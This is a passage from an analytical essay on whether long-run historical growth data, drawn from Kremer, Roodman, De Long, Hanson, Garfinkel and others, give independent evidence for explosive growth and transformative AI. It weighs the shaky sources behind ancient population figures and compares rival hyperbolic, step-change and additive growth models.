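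Growth theory has moved in the same direction. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reviews models in which the outcome depends on how easily machines substitute for people, which tasks remain bottlenecks, and how research produces new ideas. According to the review, Davidson's own 2026 work identifies demanding conditions that automated AI research must meet to cause explosive growth. These models build on the feedback-loop argument but don't need its ancient data.

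Work on AI still cites the older literature. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* cites Kremer's paper alongside modern models of research and forecasts of self-improving AI. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), on the problems of predicting long-term technological change, cites Davidson's report and "A Law of Acceleration", which the American historian Henry Adams wrote in 1904. The belief that history is speeding up therefore predates most of the figures that people now fit.

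### When a second piece of evidence counts

A forecaster who already has arguments about AI needs to know what a growth fit adds to them. The *likelihood ratio* measures this. It is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds on the claim by this ratio gives the new odds.

If a claim has a probability of 10%, it is true in 100 of 1,000 possible worlds. Suppose some evidence appears in 60% of the worlds where the claim is true and 20% of those where it is false, a likelihood ratio of 3. Seeing that evidence leaves 60 worlds where the claim is true and 180 where it is false, so the probability rises to 25%.

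Now suppose the forecaster gets a second piece of evidence, also with a ratio of 3. If it is independent of the first, it appears in 60% of the 60 remaining true worlds and 20% of the 180 remaining false ones. That leaves 36 of each, so the probability rises to 50%. If it only repeats the first, like a newspaper article about a study the forecaster has already read, it appears in all 240 remaining worlds and the probability stays at 25%.

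The quantity to look at is therefore the ratio for the new evidence *given* the old:

P(new evidence | claim true, old evidence) / P(new evidence | claim false, old evidence)

Evidence is independent in the sense that matters here if it still shifts the probability once the forecaster has counted the other arguments. The likelihood ratio conditional on those arguments measures this shift. If the new evidence has a ratio of 3 on its own, it counts in full when the conditional ratio is also 3 and adds nothing when the conditional ratio is 1. Most real cases fall in between. A conditional ratio of 1.5, for example, would raise the probability from 25% to about 33%.

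A growth record can affect the probability of transformative AI only through some theory of how growth works, so it is weaker evidence about transformative AI than about the theory. Suppose a forecaster gives the feedback-loop theory a 50% chance of being right. She puts transformative AI this century at 15% if the theory is right and 5% if it is wrong, which makes 10% overall. She then sees a growth record that is three times as likely if the theory is right as if it is wrong. Her confidence in the theory rises to 75%, but her probability of transformative AI rises only to 12.5%. The record's likelihood ratio is 3 for the theory but only about 1.3 for transformative AI.

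These numbers are illustrative, but the weakening is general. It is smaller when the theory makes a larger difference to the chance of transformative AI, for instance 19% if the theory is true and 1% if it is false. How large that difference should be depends on whether AI will be able to replace researchers, which is a question about AI.

Counting publications can also mislead, because four of them present a projection from the same fit. The projection comes from Roodman's fit. Davidson discusses it, the forum post converts it into AI dates, and Karnofsky includes it in his tables. Davidson also thanks Karnofsky for prompting his report and Roodman for reviewing it, and Karnofsky tells his readers that Open Philanthropy produced both growth analyses. There is nothing improper in this.

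### How a growth fit can lose its independence

A model's fit to historical data may not be independent evidence for a theory if that theory helped produce the data. Nobody measured world output in 5000 BCE, so scholars had to fill the gaps with assumptions. If they had assumed that larger populations grow faster, a regression would find that larger populations grow faster, whatever had really happened. Even a close fit would then be equally likely whether the theory was true or false, which means a likelihood ratio of 1 and no evidence either way.

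The choice of equation can also determine the forecast, because every hyperbolic curve ends in an explosion. Imagined worlds with the same history up to 2019 could then diverge, with growth exploding later in the century in one and never exceeding 3% in the other. A hyperbolic curve fitted to that shared history would give the same explosion date in both. The history may be informative about which of these worlds we live in, but a forecaster can't count the predicted explosion as evidence beyond the history itself.

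The step from growth to AI can still be circular. A forecaster may believe that machines will soon do the work of researchers, conclude that the feedback loop will restart, and then cite the loop as a reason to expect transformative AI. The history may well support the claim that more researchers mean faster growth, but it doesn't make the forecaster's initial belief about machines any more probable.

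An argument can depend on others and still be sound. If AI can replace workers throughout the economy, and if more research effort speeds up progress enough, explosive growth may well follow. Someone who accepts both premises should take that conclusion seriously, even though it gives no separate reason to believe the premises. A forecaster who expects very capable AI can also use the argument to work out what that belief implies about growth, and which premise to examine if the answer seems absurd.

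### The outside view and its reference class

Roodman defends his exercise as an *outside view*, a term from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Someone planning to write a textbook takes an inside view when she adds up the time each chapter should need, and an outside view when she asks how long similar books took other people. Kahneman and Tversky found in 1979 that adding the outside view makes forecasts more accurate. Roodman notes that the idea has since spread to project management and current-affairs forecasting.

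Roodman treats the conventional forecast, that the world economy will grow by 2.5% a year or less, as the inside view. For the outside view, he sets aside the details behind that forecast and looks at how growth rates have changed over the long run. He thinks the disagreement between the two can be informative, and he doesn't want the outside view to replace the conventional forecast. Used this way, the growth record mainly challenges confident forecasts that growth will stay slow.

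The usual objection concerns the *reference class*, the set of cases a forecaster treats as similar. A textbook author can look up hundreds of other textbooks, but the world economy has only one history. To get a range of outcomes from it, Roodman has to treat the Bronze Age and the 20th century as products of the same process and connect them with an equation. His base rate is therefore the output of a model rather than a count of how often something happened.

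Choosing the cases also requires theory. Roodman uses output rather than population and starts after the development of language, and both choices reflect judgements about what causes growth. His projected dates depend heavily on whether he uses output or population.

The conventional forecast has the same problem. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares scenarios ranging from a modest boost in growth to Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction of 30% or more a year. It calls 2.07% a year "the historical trend", and in its milder scenarios growth returns to that rate after a temporary boost. That is a reasonable description of recent decades, but over twelve thousand years the trend has been for growth to accelerate.

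A survey of growth experts that Davidson cites had a similar limitation. On average, the experts expected world output per person to grow by 2.1% a year until 2100, and every one of them thought it 90% likely that average growth would stay below 5%. Before they answered, the organisers showed them growth rates for 1900 to 2000 and asked a warm-up question about recent growth in the United States, but didn't mention the longer acceleration or anything that might cause explosive growth. The experts might have given the same answers anyway, but we can't use the survey to decide which period is the right guide because the organisers had already chosen one.

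Other outside views give different answers. Karnofsky describes an Open Philanthropy report that considers only how long people have tried to build human-level AI, how much they have invested, and that they had not yet succeeded. It puts the probability of success by 2100 at about 20%. Roodman's curve implies that explosive growth this century is almost certain. Both ignore the details of AI research, so preferring outside views is no reason to choose one over the other.

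Roodman answers that declaring a complete break with the past is also a theoretical claim, and a more complicated one than assuming that the same process continues. This is a fair objection to dismissing the long record without an explanation. The objection is weaker when there is evidence of a particular break, as there is here. The demographic transition changed the link between output and population that the feedback loop depends on.

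The objection shows that an outside view can't be free of theory. But the fit could still be independent of arguments about AI, because Roodman's reasons for choosing his data concern innovation and language, not computers. It is less independent of Davidson's first argument, which applies the same theory of growth to AI workers. The fit may support that theory, which may in turn support a conclusion about AI, but a forecaster should count these two steps as one line of evidence.

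## Are the historical data independent of the theory they are used to test?

Nearly all the long-run growth fits depend on two sources. Population figures before 1900 come mostly from the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. Output figures come mostly from the economist Angus Maddison, who estimated world income as far back as 1 CE. Ancient censuses, such as those of Rome and China, covered only parts of the world. For everything else, scholars relied on assumptions, and the value of the fits depends on whether those assumptions already included the theory being tested.

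### Where the population figures come from

For populations before 10,000 BCE, Kremer's table relies on a 1960 *Scientific American* article by the ecologist Edward Deevey. It uses the atlas for 10,000 BCE to 1900, and mainly United Nations figures after that. Deevey estimated population by multiplying the area humans occupied by a guess at how densely they lived. Roodman reports that for 300,000 BCE, Deevey assumed 0.012 people per square kilometre across 85 million square kilometres, which gives about a million people.

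Hanson (2000) dismissed Deevey's numbers as "forty year old speculations" and replaced them with two newer estimates. Roodman checked the newer estimates and went back to Deevey's. One was based on genetic evidence about the ancestors of people alive today, which can't show how many other people lived at the same time. The other seemed to contain an arithmetic error, because the area and density in the original paper multiply to 9.65 million people, but the paper gives half a million.

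For dates after 200 BCE, McEvedy and Jones added up other scholars' regional estimates, which relied mainly on historical sources such as censuses. For earlier dates they had only archaeology and anthropology. Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, notes that their estimate for before 10,000 BCE rests partly on how densely gorillas live today. In Kremer's table, world population is 7 million in 4000 BCE, 14 million in 3000, 27 million in 2000 and 50 million in 1000. These figures roughly double every thousand years, which looks more like a rule of thumb than measurements.

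Later series mostly repeat these numbers. According to Newberry, Maddison used the atlas to fill gaps and relied on it heavily for every date before 1500. The HYDE database, which climate modellers use, is almost identical to the atlas until the mid-20th century. McEvedy and Jones had relied on estimates from decades earlier. *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (De Long 1998) takes its populations from Kremer, and Hanson took most of his output series from De Long. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) also uses Kremer's populations.

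Agreement among these sources is therefore weak evidence that they are accurate. De Long remarks that the published totals are close together, but that this does not make them correct. Roodman writes that they rarely differ by more than 30%, but some of the gaps are much larger. The atlas puts the population around 1 CE at 170 million, while Kremer's appendix also lists 133 million from Deevey, 256 million from the economist Colin Clark and about 300 million from the demographer John Durand. For 4000 BCE, Deevey gives 86.5 million and the atlas gives 7 million. Even for 1700, Klein Goldewijk (2005) cites totals from 410 to 679 million.

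Deevey's series also has a different shape. Its population grows by 0.07% a year from 8000 to 4000 BCE, then by only 0.01% a year over the next four thousand years. Yet when Kremer repeated his regression on Deevey's figures, he got almost the same slope. He took this as a sign that measurement error doesn't threaten his result. But a few modern growth rates largely determine the slope, so it would be much the same with quite different ancient populations.

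### Did the compilers assume what the fits later found?

Some historical population estimates are based on assumed growth rates. Newberry reports that Durand graded Clark's population estimates from A to D and gave most of them a D, meaning that Clark had started from an assumed growth rate, without evidence specific to the period or region. Jean-Noël Biraben, who compiled another series, explained that he had collected published figures, drawn a curve through them and extended it into the past. Growth rates estimated from such series partly reflect the compilers' assumptions. Newberry adds that worries about overpopulation may have influenced some 20th-century estimates.

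Kremer warned that the data might reflect an "implicit model" in the minds of the people who constructed them, but he gave two reasons to doubt that it favored his own. First, McEvedy and Jones seem to have believed in a different theory, in which population jumps after a major invention such as farming and then levels off until the next one. Second, if they filled gaps by assuming steady percentage growth, they would have made history look exponential, which would also bias the data against his model.

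He argued that random errors work against the theory too. If a scholar puts the population in some year too low, growth from that year to the next date will look too fast. A low population will then appear alongside high growth, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Random errors should therefore hide a real relationship between population and growth rather than create a false one.

These replies deal with the most damaging charge, that the compilers assumed hyperbolic growth and the economists then found it in the data, but they deal less well with a looser kind of circularity. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, Guinnane (2023) argues that McEvedy and Jones often inferred a country's population from their view of its economy. If they thought an economy had stagnated, they would tend to give it a stagnant population. A researcher who then uses population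 to measure economic progress is treating their opinion of the economy as evidence about it.

Guinnane also points out that their rounding produces errors that are not random in the way standard statistical methods assume, and Kremer's argument about random errors depends on that assumption. Guinnane judges the figures for most countries before 1500 to be little more than guesses. Mistakes about single countries partly cancel in a world total, but they cancel less when the same two authors made similar judgements about many countries.

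### Inferring income from population

World output is population multiplied by income per person, and evidence on ancient incomes is even thinner than evidence on population. Maddison published world estimates for the years 1, 1000, 1500, 1600, 1700 and 1820, and then at shorter intervals. Some of the growth between those dates was also assumed. According to De Long, Maddison's preferred approach in the 1990s was to assume that from 1500 to 1820 income per person did not grow in Asia and Africa, grew 0.1% a year in Latin America and Eastern Europe, and grew 0.2% a year in Western Europe. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* (2025) still uses Maddison's figures, combined with newer sources, in a series that begins in 1 CE.

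Economists have inferred income from population for periods before and between Maddison's dates. From the early 19th century until about the Second World War, world population grew faster when average income was higher, and each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with an extra $1,165 of income per person. De Long reasoned as a Malthusian that income above subsistence allows a population to grow, so its growth rate should indicate its income. He then applied the modern relationship to Kremer's population growth rates back to one million BCE.

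With population almost constant, this formula gives an income of about $340 a year in 1990 dollars. Population growth of 0.1% a year adds about $117, so income in the series rises whenever population growth speeds up. Before the adjustment for new goods described below, output in De Long's series triples between 1500 and 1800, and nearly a third of its growth rate comes from rising income per person. That third contains no information about wages, harvests or trade, because the formula's only historical input is population.

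One odd result is that the lowest income in the whole million years is $331, in 1300, because population in the series stagnates and then falls around that date. Roodman doubts that a relationship from the period when the world was escaping Malthusian conditions can describe the earlier period, when it was still in them. The method also does poorly in a partial test against estimates that Maddison published later. Those estimates show average income falling from $467 to $453 between 1 and 1000 CE, while De Long's formula shows it rising from $404 to $494.

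De Long's preferred series also depends on an assumption about new goods. About three quarters of present spending goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, so he multiplied the growth of output per person since then by an extra factor of four, a choice he calls somewhat arbitrary. This adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth over the past two centuries and nothing to earlier growth. Hanson fitted his model to this version. Roodman leaves the adjustment out, arguing that goods also became better and more varied between 800 and 1800 and nobody knows by how much.

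Roodman sets income at a subsistence level of $400 a year for 10,000 BCE and all earlier dates, so before then output grows exactly as fast as population. From 10,000 BCE to 1500 he uses Maddison's incomes where they exist and fills the gaps by assuming that the logarithm of income changes in proportion to the logarithm of population. With Maddison's incomes and Kremer's populations, this means income rises 3% each time population doubles between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE.

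Over those ten thousand years, population rises more than fortyfold and average income by about a sixth. The earliest part of the output series therefore mostly reflects population, so fitting output instead of population does not add a second record of ancient growth. Roodman's rule may also get the direction of income wrong over shorter periods. Historians think average income in Europe rose after the Black Death, when fewer people shared the same land. In his series, average world income falls from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400 because population fell.

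Newer research on single countries can conflict with the world totals. In November 2025 economic historians published a decade-by-decade series for China in which income per person rises from $380 in 220 BCE to $1,430 in 1000 CE, then falls to about $550 by the early 20th century. Kremer's appendix gives China 66 million of the world's 265 million people in 1000, who at $1,430 each would have produced about $94 billion. But Maddison's average income implies only about $120 billion for the whole world, which would leave people outside China with an average of roughly $130 a year, a third of subsistence. At least one of these estimates must be far off, and some historians of China doubt that the surviving sources can support such a series.

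### How much depends on the year 1 CE

If population growth was already speeding up before the modern era, it should have been faster between 1 and 1500 CE than in the ten thousand years before. In Kremer's table, it averaged 0.04% a year from 10,000 BCE to 1 CE, as the population rose from 4 million to 170 million, and 0.06% a year from 1 to 1500 CE, as the population rose to 425 million.

This comparison is very sensitive to the population figure for 1 CE. A higher figure makes growth faster in the first period and slower in the second. The effect on the second period is much larger because the same change is spread over 1,500 years instead of 10,000. The table changes only the 1 CE figure and keeps those for 10,000 BCE and 1500 CE fixed.

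| Estimate for about 1 CE | Population | Annual growth, 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | Annual growth, 1 to 1500 CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deevey | 133 million | 0.035% | 0.078% |
| McEvedy and Jones | 170 million | 0.037% | 0.061% |
| McEvedy and Jones, raised by half | 255 million | 0.042% | 0.034% |
| Durand, midpoint | 300 million | 0.043% | 0.023% |

Raising the atlas figure for 1 CE by half, to almost exactly Clark's estimate of 256 million, turns an acceleration into a slowdown. The growth rates before and after 1 CE are equal if the population in that year was about 231 million, 36% above the atlas figure. Durand also gives a higher population for 1500, but using both his figures would raise growth after 1 CE only to 0.035%, still slower than before 1 CE. HYDE gives an uncertainty of plus or minus 75% for population around 1 CE. The population data therefore cannot show whether growth sped up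 between the spread of farming and 1500.

### Garfinkel's review

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) tested the hypothesis that growth rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the 20th century, and found very little support for it. The seven population totals in Kremer's table for 10,000 to 400 BCE all go back, as far as Garfinkel could tell, to a single speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier.

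Garfinkel also fitted the growth equation to population data that stopped at 1700 and got a range for B of about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes zero, which would mean exponential growth, so the premodern data alone do not establish that the growth rate rose. They do not rule out hyperbolic growth either, because the top of the range is close to the 0.56 that Roodman estimated from the full population record. Garfinkel thinks the data are too unreliable for the test to mean much in any case.

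He therefore looked for evidence that didn't depend on the same guesses. Archaeologists can estimate past populations by counting radiocarbon-dated remains, assuming that more people leave more bones, tools and hearths. In several regions these counts show a burst of rapid growth between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, which the original studies usually connect with the start of intensive agriculture. Such bursts don't look like one smooth acceleration. They also suggest that growth before 1 CE may have been as fast as in the centuries after it.

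Radiocarbon counts also have weaknesses. Newberry explains that some kinds of remains disappear over time, and that the amount people leave behind depends on more than how many of them there are. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who replied to Garfinkel, distrusted the method most for the periods that matter here, when people were changing how they lived and what they made. Garfinkel gave about a one-in-three chance that the counts are practically useless for choosing between the two pictures of growth.

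Methods that do not depend on the atlas give conflicting results on whether farming sped up population growth at all, so they can hardly determine the value of B. Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2015), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, found that early farming societies in Europe grew no faster than foraging societies in North America at the same time. Newberry, however, cites a genetic study in which population growth became five times as fast after the invention of agriculture.

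Christiano expected only one source, reconstructions of China's population, to be informative by itself. Garfinkel thought the better-grounded series were at least weakly in tension with hyperbolic growth. Christiano thought a noisy version of steady acceleration fitted the Chinese figures well enough, and probably better than a few separate phases of exponential growth would. Neither reported a formal test of the two models on these data.

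Garfinkel concluded that growth certainly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but that there is almost no evidence that this rise continued an older hyperbolic trend. A one-off transition fits the evidence at least as well. He saw less reason than before to expect a future explosion of growth, and said there is significant ignorance about premodern growth.

### Which errors the tests cover

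B also changed only modestly in the error tests that moved Roodman's median explosion year only to 2043 and 2050. B rose from 0.55 to 0.62 when he raised all his output figures by their estimated uncertainty, and fell to 0.49 when he lowered them. He also gave the oldest observations a third of the weight of modern ones.

The upward test is more demanding than it looks, because it removes most of the premodern acceleration. It multiplies output by 2.7 in 10,000 BCE, by 2.1 in 1 CE and by about 1.4 in 1500. Without this adjustment, output growth based on Maddison's incomes and Kremer's populations rises from 0.039% a year before 1 CE to 0.074% between 1 and 1500. With it, growth rises only from about 0.037% to 0.045%. B is still higher than it was before the adjustment.

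The reason is that B depends mainly on the contrast between ancient growth of well under 0.1% a year and modern growth of several per cent. Raising the ancient output figures narrows the range of output over which growth rises, so the fitted relationship becomes steeper. Relying on this contrast protects the estimate against many mistakes in the atlas, but it also means that a high B is not evidence that growth was already accelerating before 1500.

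Both tests move every figure in the same direction, by an amount that shrinks gradually towards the present. Real errors could easily run in opposite directions at neighbouring dates, with the population estimate too low in 1 CE and too high a few centuries earlier. As another check, Roodman replaced his output figures with De Long's. Both economists used populations from the atlas, so this check compares two ways of inferring income from the same numbers and wouldn't detect a mistake in the atlas.

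Christiano accepted much of the criticism of the data but disagreed about how much it matters. He agreed that the figures for 1 to 1500 CE are too noisy to show an acceleration, but he thought this removes one data point from the case for continuous acceleration. Growth was very slow before farming, faster afterwards and far faster after 1500, and this pattern remains without the disputed centuries.

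He supported this with a calculation. Suppose population grew fivefold between 1 and 1700 CE. If it had grown at the same rate during the previous ten thousand years, it would have multiplied about 13,000 times over that period. The atlas shows it multiplying about 42 times, and errors in the ancient figures are unlikely to be large enough to explain the gap. So growth must have been slower before 1 CE than after it. But the result depends on how much growth one assumes after 1 CE. If population only doubled between 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold rise beforehand, and plausible errors could explain the difference between 100 and 42.

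The argument is much stronger over longer periods. Using Deevey's figures, Kremer puts population growth between 200,000 and 10,000 BCE at less than 0.00073% a year. If the world had 40 million people in 10,000 BCE instead of 4 million, that rate would rise only to about 0.002%, and growth over the next ten thousand years would still be more than seven times as fast. Christiano conceded that growth of exactly zero before farming would count against continuous acceleration, because hyperbolic growth is slow at first but not zero. Newberry finds essentially no sustained growth among hunter-gatherers in the HYDE data, but those data are far too poor to distinguish zero growth from nearly zero.

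The rise after 1500 is clear, but its exact course is uncertain. Garfinkel notes that population figures for most of the world are guesswork before 1800, and that even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%. The period also began with an unusual event, the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas, which many historians credit with much of the population growth in Europe and Asia.

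The long-run rise in growth is well supported, but its path between the Stone Age and about 1500 is largely unknown. Roodman's few dozen output figures carry much less information than the same number of independent measurements would, and they do little to show whether growth increased continuously or in a few large steps.

### Evidence from isolated regions

Kremer's comparison of regions that rising seas had cut off from one another does not depend on estimates of ancient world population. It uses only land areas and a rough idea of how advanced each region was in 1500, so an error in the atlas's population estimate for 3000 BCE would not change the ranking of the regions.

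The sample is even smaller than five regions suggests, though. Flinders Island's population had died out by 1500, which could have happened on one tiny island for many reasons. Without the island, the probability that the regions would rank in order of size by chance rises from 1 in 120 to 1 in 24. Both figures also assume the ranking was unknown beforehand, but everyone already knew that the Old World was the most technologically advanced region in 1500.

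The comparison also depends partly on the atlas, which supplies most of the population densities. Its figure for the Americas, 14 million people, is at the low end of published estimates. A higher figure would leave the ranking unchanged but widen the gap between the real population of the Americas and the much smaller one that Kremer's model predicts. Estimates of Tasmania's density range from 0.018 to 0.074 people per square kilometre, so it could be lower or higher than mainland Australia's 0.026. Kremer argues that Tasmania has better land, since more than half of the mainland is desert.

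Some details support the proposed mechanism more directly than the ranking does. Archaeological finds show that the Tasmanians once made bone tools and later lost the skill, which suggests that a population of a few thousand may be too small even to preserve what it knows. Kremer also mentions Britain, which lost its land bridge to Europe around 5500 BCE and then fell behind. Immigrants brought farming there around 4000 BCE and metalworking around 2300 BCE. Early Japan seems to have had a similar history.

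Geography is the main rival explanation. Roodman cites the geographer Jared Diamond's argument that Africa's north-south orientation created ecological barriers to the spread of innovations. Kremer counts sub-Saharan Africa as part of the Old World even though the Sahara allowed very little technological contact. When he treats it as a separate region and also assumes a larger population in 10,000 BCE, his model's prediction for the Americas comes much closer to the estimated density. Where he draws the boundaries therefore affects how closely the model fits the estimates, but mostly not how the regions rank.

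A better test would be to fit the growth equation separately to each region over the millennia before the regions came into contact. Roodman considered this because the regions could have provided independent trials of his model, but decided the data were inadequate. For the Americas, the atlas has only seven population estimates between 10,000 BCE and 1500 CE. Eurasia has more, but it makes up so much of the world total that fitting it alone gives nearly the same result as fitting the whole world.

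## Do other models fit the past equally well and predict something else?

The early record is so uncertain that equations of quite different shapes can match it. Robin Hanson describes history as a sequence of exponential phases, each far faster than the last, and his equation predicts that output will eventually double every few weeks. Garfinkel suspects a single change around the Industrial Revolution, which would leave future growth near its present rate. A group of economists including Thomas Philippon argues that productivity rises by constant amounts rather than constant percentages, so percentage growth would slowly fade.

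### A sequence of growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised until the end of 2000) divides human history into hunting and gathering, then farming, then industry, and assumes that each of these *modes* has its own constant growth rate. A new mode begins as a tiny part of the economy but grows faster than the rest, so it eventually makes up most of output and raises the overall growth rate to its own.

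The simplest way to combine an old mode x and a new mode y is to add them. The economy's growth rate is then the average of the two rates, weighted by size. Hanson also tries a more flexible formula, which economists call *constant elasticity of substitution* (CES):

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, this is the simple sum. A higher value makes the change of mode sharper, which suits farming, since farmers took land from hunters. A value near zero makes the change more gradual, because the new mode affects the growth rate while it is still very small. Hanson estimates that a is 0.094 for industry, so a new mode only a thousandth the size of the old one already has a third of the weight in the average.

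He fitted both versions to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. The table gives each mode's doubling time and the date when it became the largest part of the economy.

| Mode | Modes added together | Modes combined by the CES formula |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years (4700 BCE) | 909 years (4856 BCE) |
| Unnamed | 58 years (1730) | none |
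| Industry | 15 years (1903) | 6.3 years (2020) |

Hanson reports an average error of 1.8% for the sum and 1.7% for the CES version, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. He can't easily interpret the unnamed mode, which seems to be needed only because a simple sum would otherwise change too abruptly.

The two versions fit the past almost equally well but predict different growth this century, even if no new mode arrives. In the sum, output keeps doubling every 15 years and rises about fortyfold between 2020 and 2100. In the CES version, the world is only halfway into the industrial mode in 2020, so growth keeps rising toward 11% a year. It goes from 5.5% in 2020 to nearly 8% by 2100, and output rises about 200-fold.

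To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumes that each change of mode speeds up growth by a similar factor. In the CES version, the doubling time fell by a factor of about 250 from hunting to farming and about 140 from farming to industry. He adds a comparison from before human economies existed, when the largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, about 150 times slower than the hunting mode. Dividing industry's 6.3 years by these three factors gives doubling times of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the next mode.

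He gets the date from a similar assumption about how much each mode enlarges the economy before the next one takes over. If industry is like hunting and farming in this respect, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. If he counts only the growth while a mode dominates, the dates become 2067 or 2075.

These forecasts rest on two economic transitions and an analogy with brains, and they changed as Hanson changed the model. In a message of June 1998, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he expected a doubling time between one month and four years. The sum-of-exponentials model gives doubling times from 18 days to four years. In the draft of May 2000, he wrote that if one took the model seriously, it was hard to avoid concluding that a dramatic change was likely within a century. The wording of the final abstract is more cautious, which suits the evidence better. Hanson writes there that the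 pattern "weakly suggests" that a mode with a doubling time measured in days might appear within the next century.

Roodman objects more to the theory behind the modes than to their fit. Taken literally, the formula implies that every mode has been growing from the start, so our ape-like ancestors two million years ago already had an industrial sector too small to notice. The numbers are absurd even for 1 CE, because running the 15-year doubling time back from 1903 shrinks world industry by a factor of about 10^38, to a minute fraction of a cent.

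Hanson avoids this by suggesting that a new mode may become possible only when the economy is large or dense enough, or that a larger economy may get more chances to discover one. Either way, faster growth depends on size, which is also the idea behind the hyperbolic equation. Roodman adds that if the pattern continued, the mode after next could arrive within days and double output in seconds, so the sequence would also end in a singularity. Hanson expects physical limits to intervene within a few decades.

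Hanson's model therefore predicts a different path of growth from the hyperbola, but both predict that growth will accelerate again. His model adds little independent evidence for that prediction, because both extrapolate from much the same past accelerations.

### A single step

Garfinkel doubts that one simple law describes growth from the Bronze Age to the 20th century. In an addendum to *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he explains why he leans towards a "phase transition". On this view, some barrier kept growth slow for thousands of years until it gave way around the Industrial Revolution, and the economy then moved fairly quickly to a faster kind of growth.

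The economic historian Robert Allen gives one account of how this could have happened. Expanding trade made English wages unusually high, so labour-saving machines were worth building there. England also had cheap coal to run them. Once inventing became profitable, industry and research reinforced each other, and other countries followed.

Garfinkel thinks such accounts explain several facts that a smooth law leaves out. Before industry, almost all energy came from plants that people ate, fed to animals or burned, which put a soft limit on output until fossil fuels removed it. The Industrial Revolution also began in Britain, although China had about thirty times as many people. Growth can also differ enormously between countries for reasons unrelated to size. For example, South Korea may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea for much of its history because of its institutions.

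Kremer's simplest equation also implies that if hunter-gatherers had been as numerous as people are today, their technology would have advanced as fast as ours. Garfinkel calls this kind of example an unfair stretch of the theory, but it shows how much the equation leaves out. Roodman replies that economists' term for technology also covers institutions and culture, and that these may improve faster too when more societies are experimenting.

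The British example is less of a problem for a hyperbolic model with random shocks, because shocks could easily change the date of an industrial revolution by several centuries. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that China would have had its own within 500 or 1,000 years. Garfinkel replies that almost all economic historians think China was not on course for one. They could both be right, since historians usually have a much shorter period in mind.

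A single past increase in growth gives no reason to expect another, but Garfinkel counts two, one with farming and one with industry. He thinks an outside view based on them should put the chance of at least one more above 50%. He doesn't give a date.

The probability of another step up in growth this century depends heavily on whether one counts in years or in doublings of output. Suppose growth has stepped up once since 10,000 BCE. One step in 12,000 years implies about a 0.7% chance of another between 2019 and 2100. But output has doubled only about sixteen times since then, and growth of 3% a year would double it another three and a half times by 2100. One step in sixteen doublings implies about a 20% chance of another by 2100.

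Christiano prefers to count doublings because he thinks the current growth rate roughly determines how soon growth is likely to change again. That makes sense if acceleration comes from economic activity itself. But counting doublings brings back part of the link between the economy's size and its growth, which someone who believes in a single step may well reject.

The single step can also lead to a slowdown. A commenter on Garfinkel's post suggested that there are only a limited number of transformative inventions and that people have made most of them in the past 200 years. Growth would then fall back towards zero as the remaining ones ran out. Roodman's reply to forecasts of a lasting slowdown is that each earlier slowdown ended in a burst of innovation, though he allows that this time could be different.

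Nielsen (2015), in *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth*, rejects the idea of a step. He concludes that world and regional output tended to follow hyperbolas, with no takeoff from stagnation to growth. But a close fit to a few widely spaced estimates is weak evidence against a takeoff, and 19th-century output was surprisingly high under Roodman's model.

### Additive growth

The evidence for additive growth covers a much shorter period but uses much better data. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, study *total factor productivity* (TFP), a measure of how much output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. (This is Callum Jones of the US Federal Reserve Board, not the author of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*.) Economists usually assume that TFP grows exponentially, so that each year's gain is proportional to the level already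 reached. In the additive model, the gain is the same amount each year:

exponential: next year's TFP = this year's TFP × (1 + g)

additive: next year's TFP = this year's TFP + b

The additive model belongs to the same family as the hyperbola. It is the basic growth equation with a scale effect of −1. TFP's growth rate is b divided by the level of TFP, so it halves each time TFP doubles.

If US TFP is set to 1 in 1947, it has since risen by about 0.025 a year. That was 2.5% growth at first, but only 1.25% after forty years, when TFP had doubled, and 1% after sixty. Economists who expected exponential growth have long puzzled over this productivity slowdown. The additive model predicts it, because the yearly gain stays constant as TFP rises.

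For their main test, Jones and colleagues use US data from 1890 to 2022, leaving out 1942 to 1946. At each date they estimate the current trend from earlier data and forecast TFP ten years ahead. Each forecast assigns probabilities to a range of outcomes, and a model scores well if it gave a high probability to what happened. Jones and colleagues start with 90% of the weight on the exponential model and adjust the weights as the scores accumulate.

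The weights on the two models barely change until the 1970s. TFP grew too slowly before the First World War for the models' predictions to differ much, and a jump in the trend in the 1930s then confused the comparison. But by 2022 the additive model has nearly all the weight. Its typical ten-year forecast error for the US is about a third smaller than the exponential model's. Since 1950 it has had smaller errors in 22 of 23 countries, usually little more than half the size of the exponential model's. TFP in South Korea and Taiwan rose along nearly straight lines even during their "miracle" decades, but the evidence for China is ambiguous.

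If the US gain stays at 0.025 a year, TFP growth will fall from 0.9% in 2019 to 0.5% in 2100. Output per hour grows faster than TFP because a more productive economy also accumulates more capital per worker. If capital receives a third of income, its growth will fall from about 1.3% to 0.8%. Output per hour in 2100 will then be about 2.3 times its 2019 level, compared with three times if growth stayed at 1.3%.

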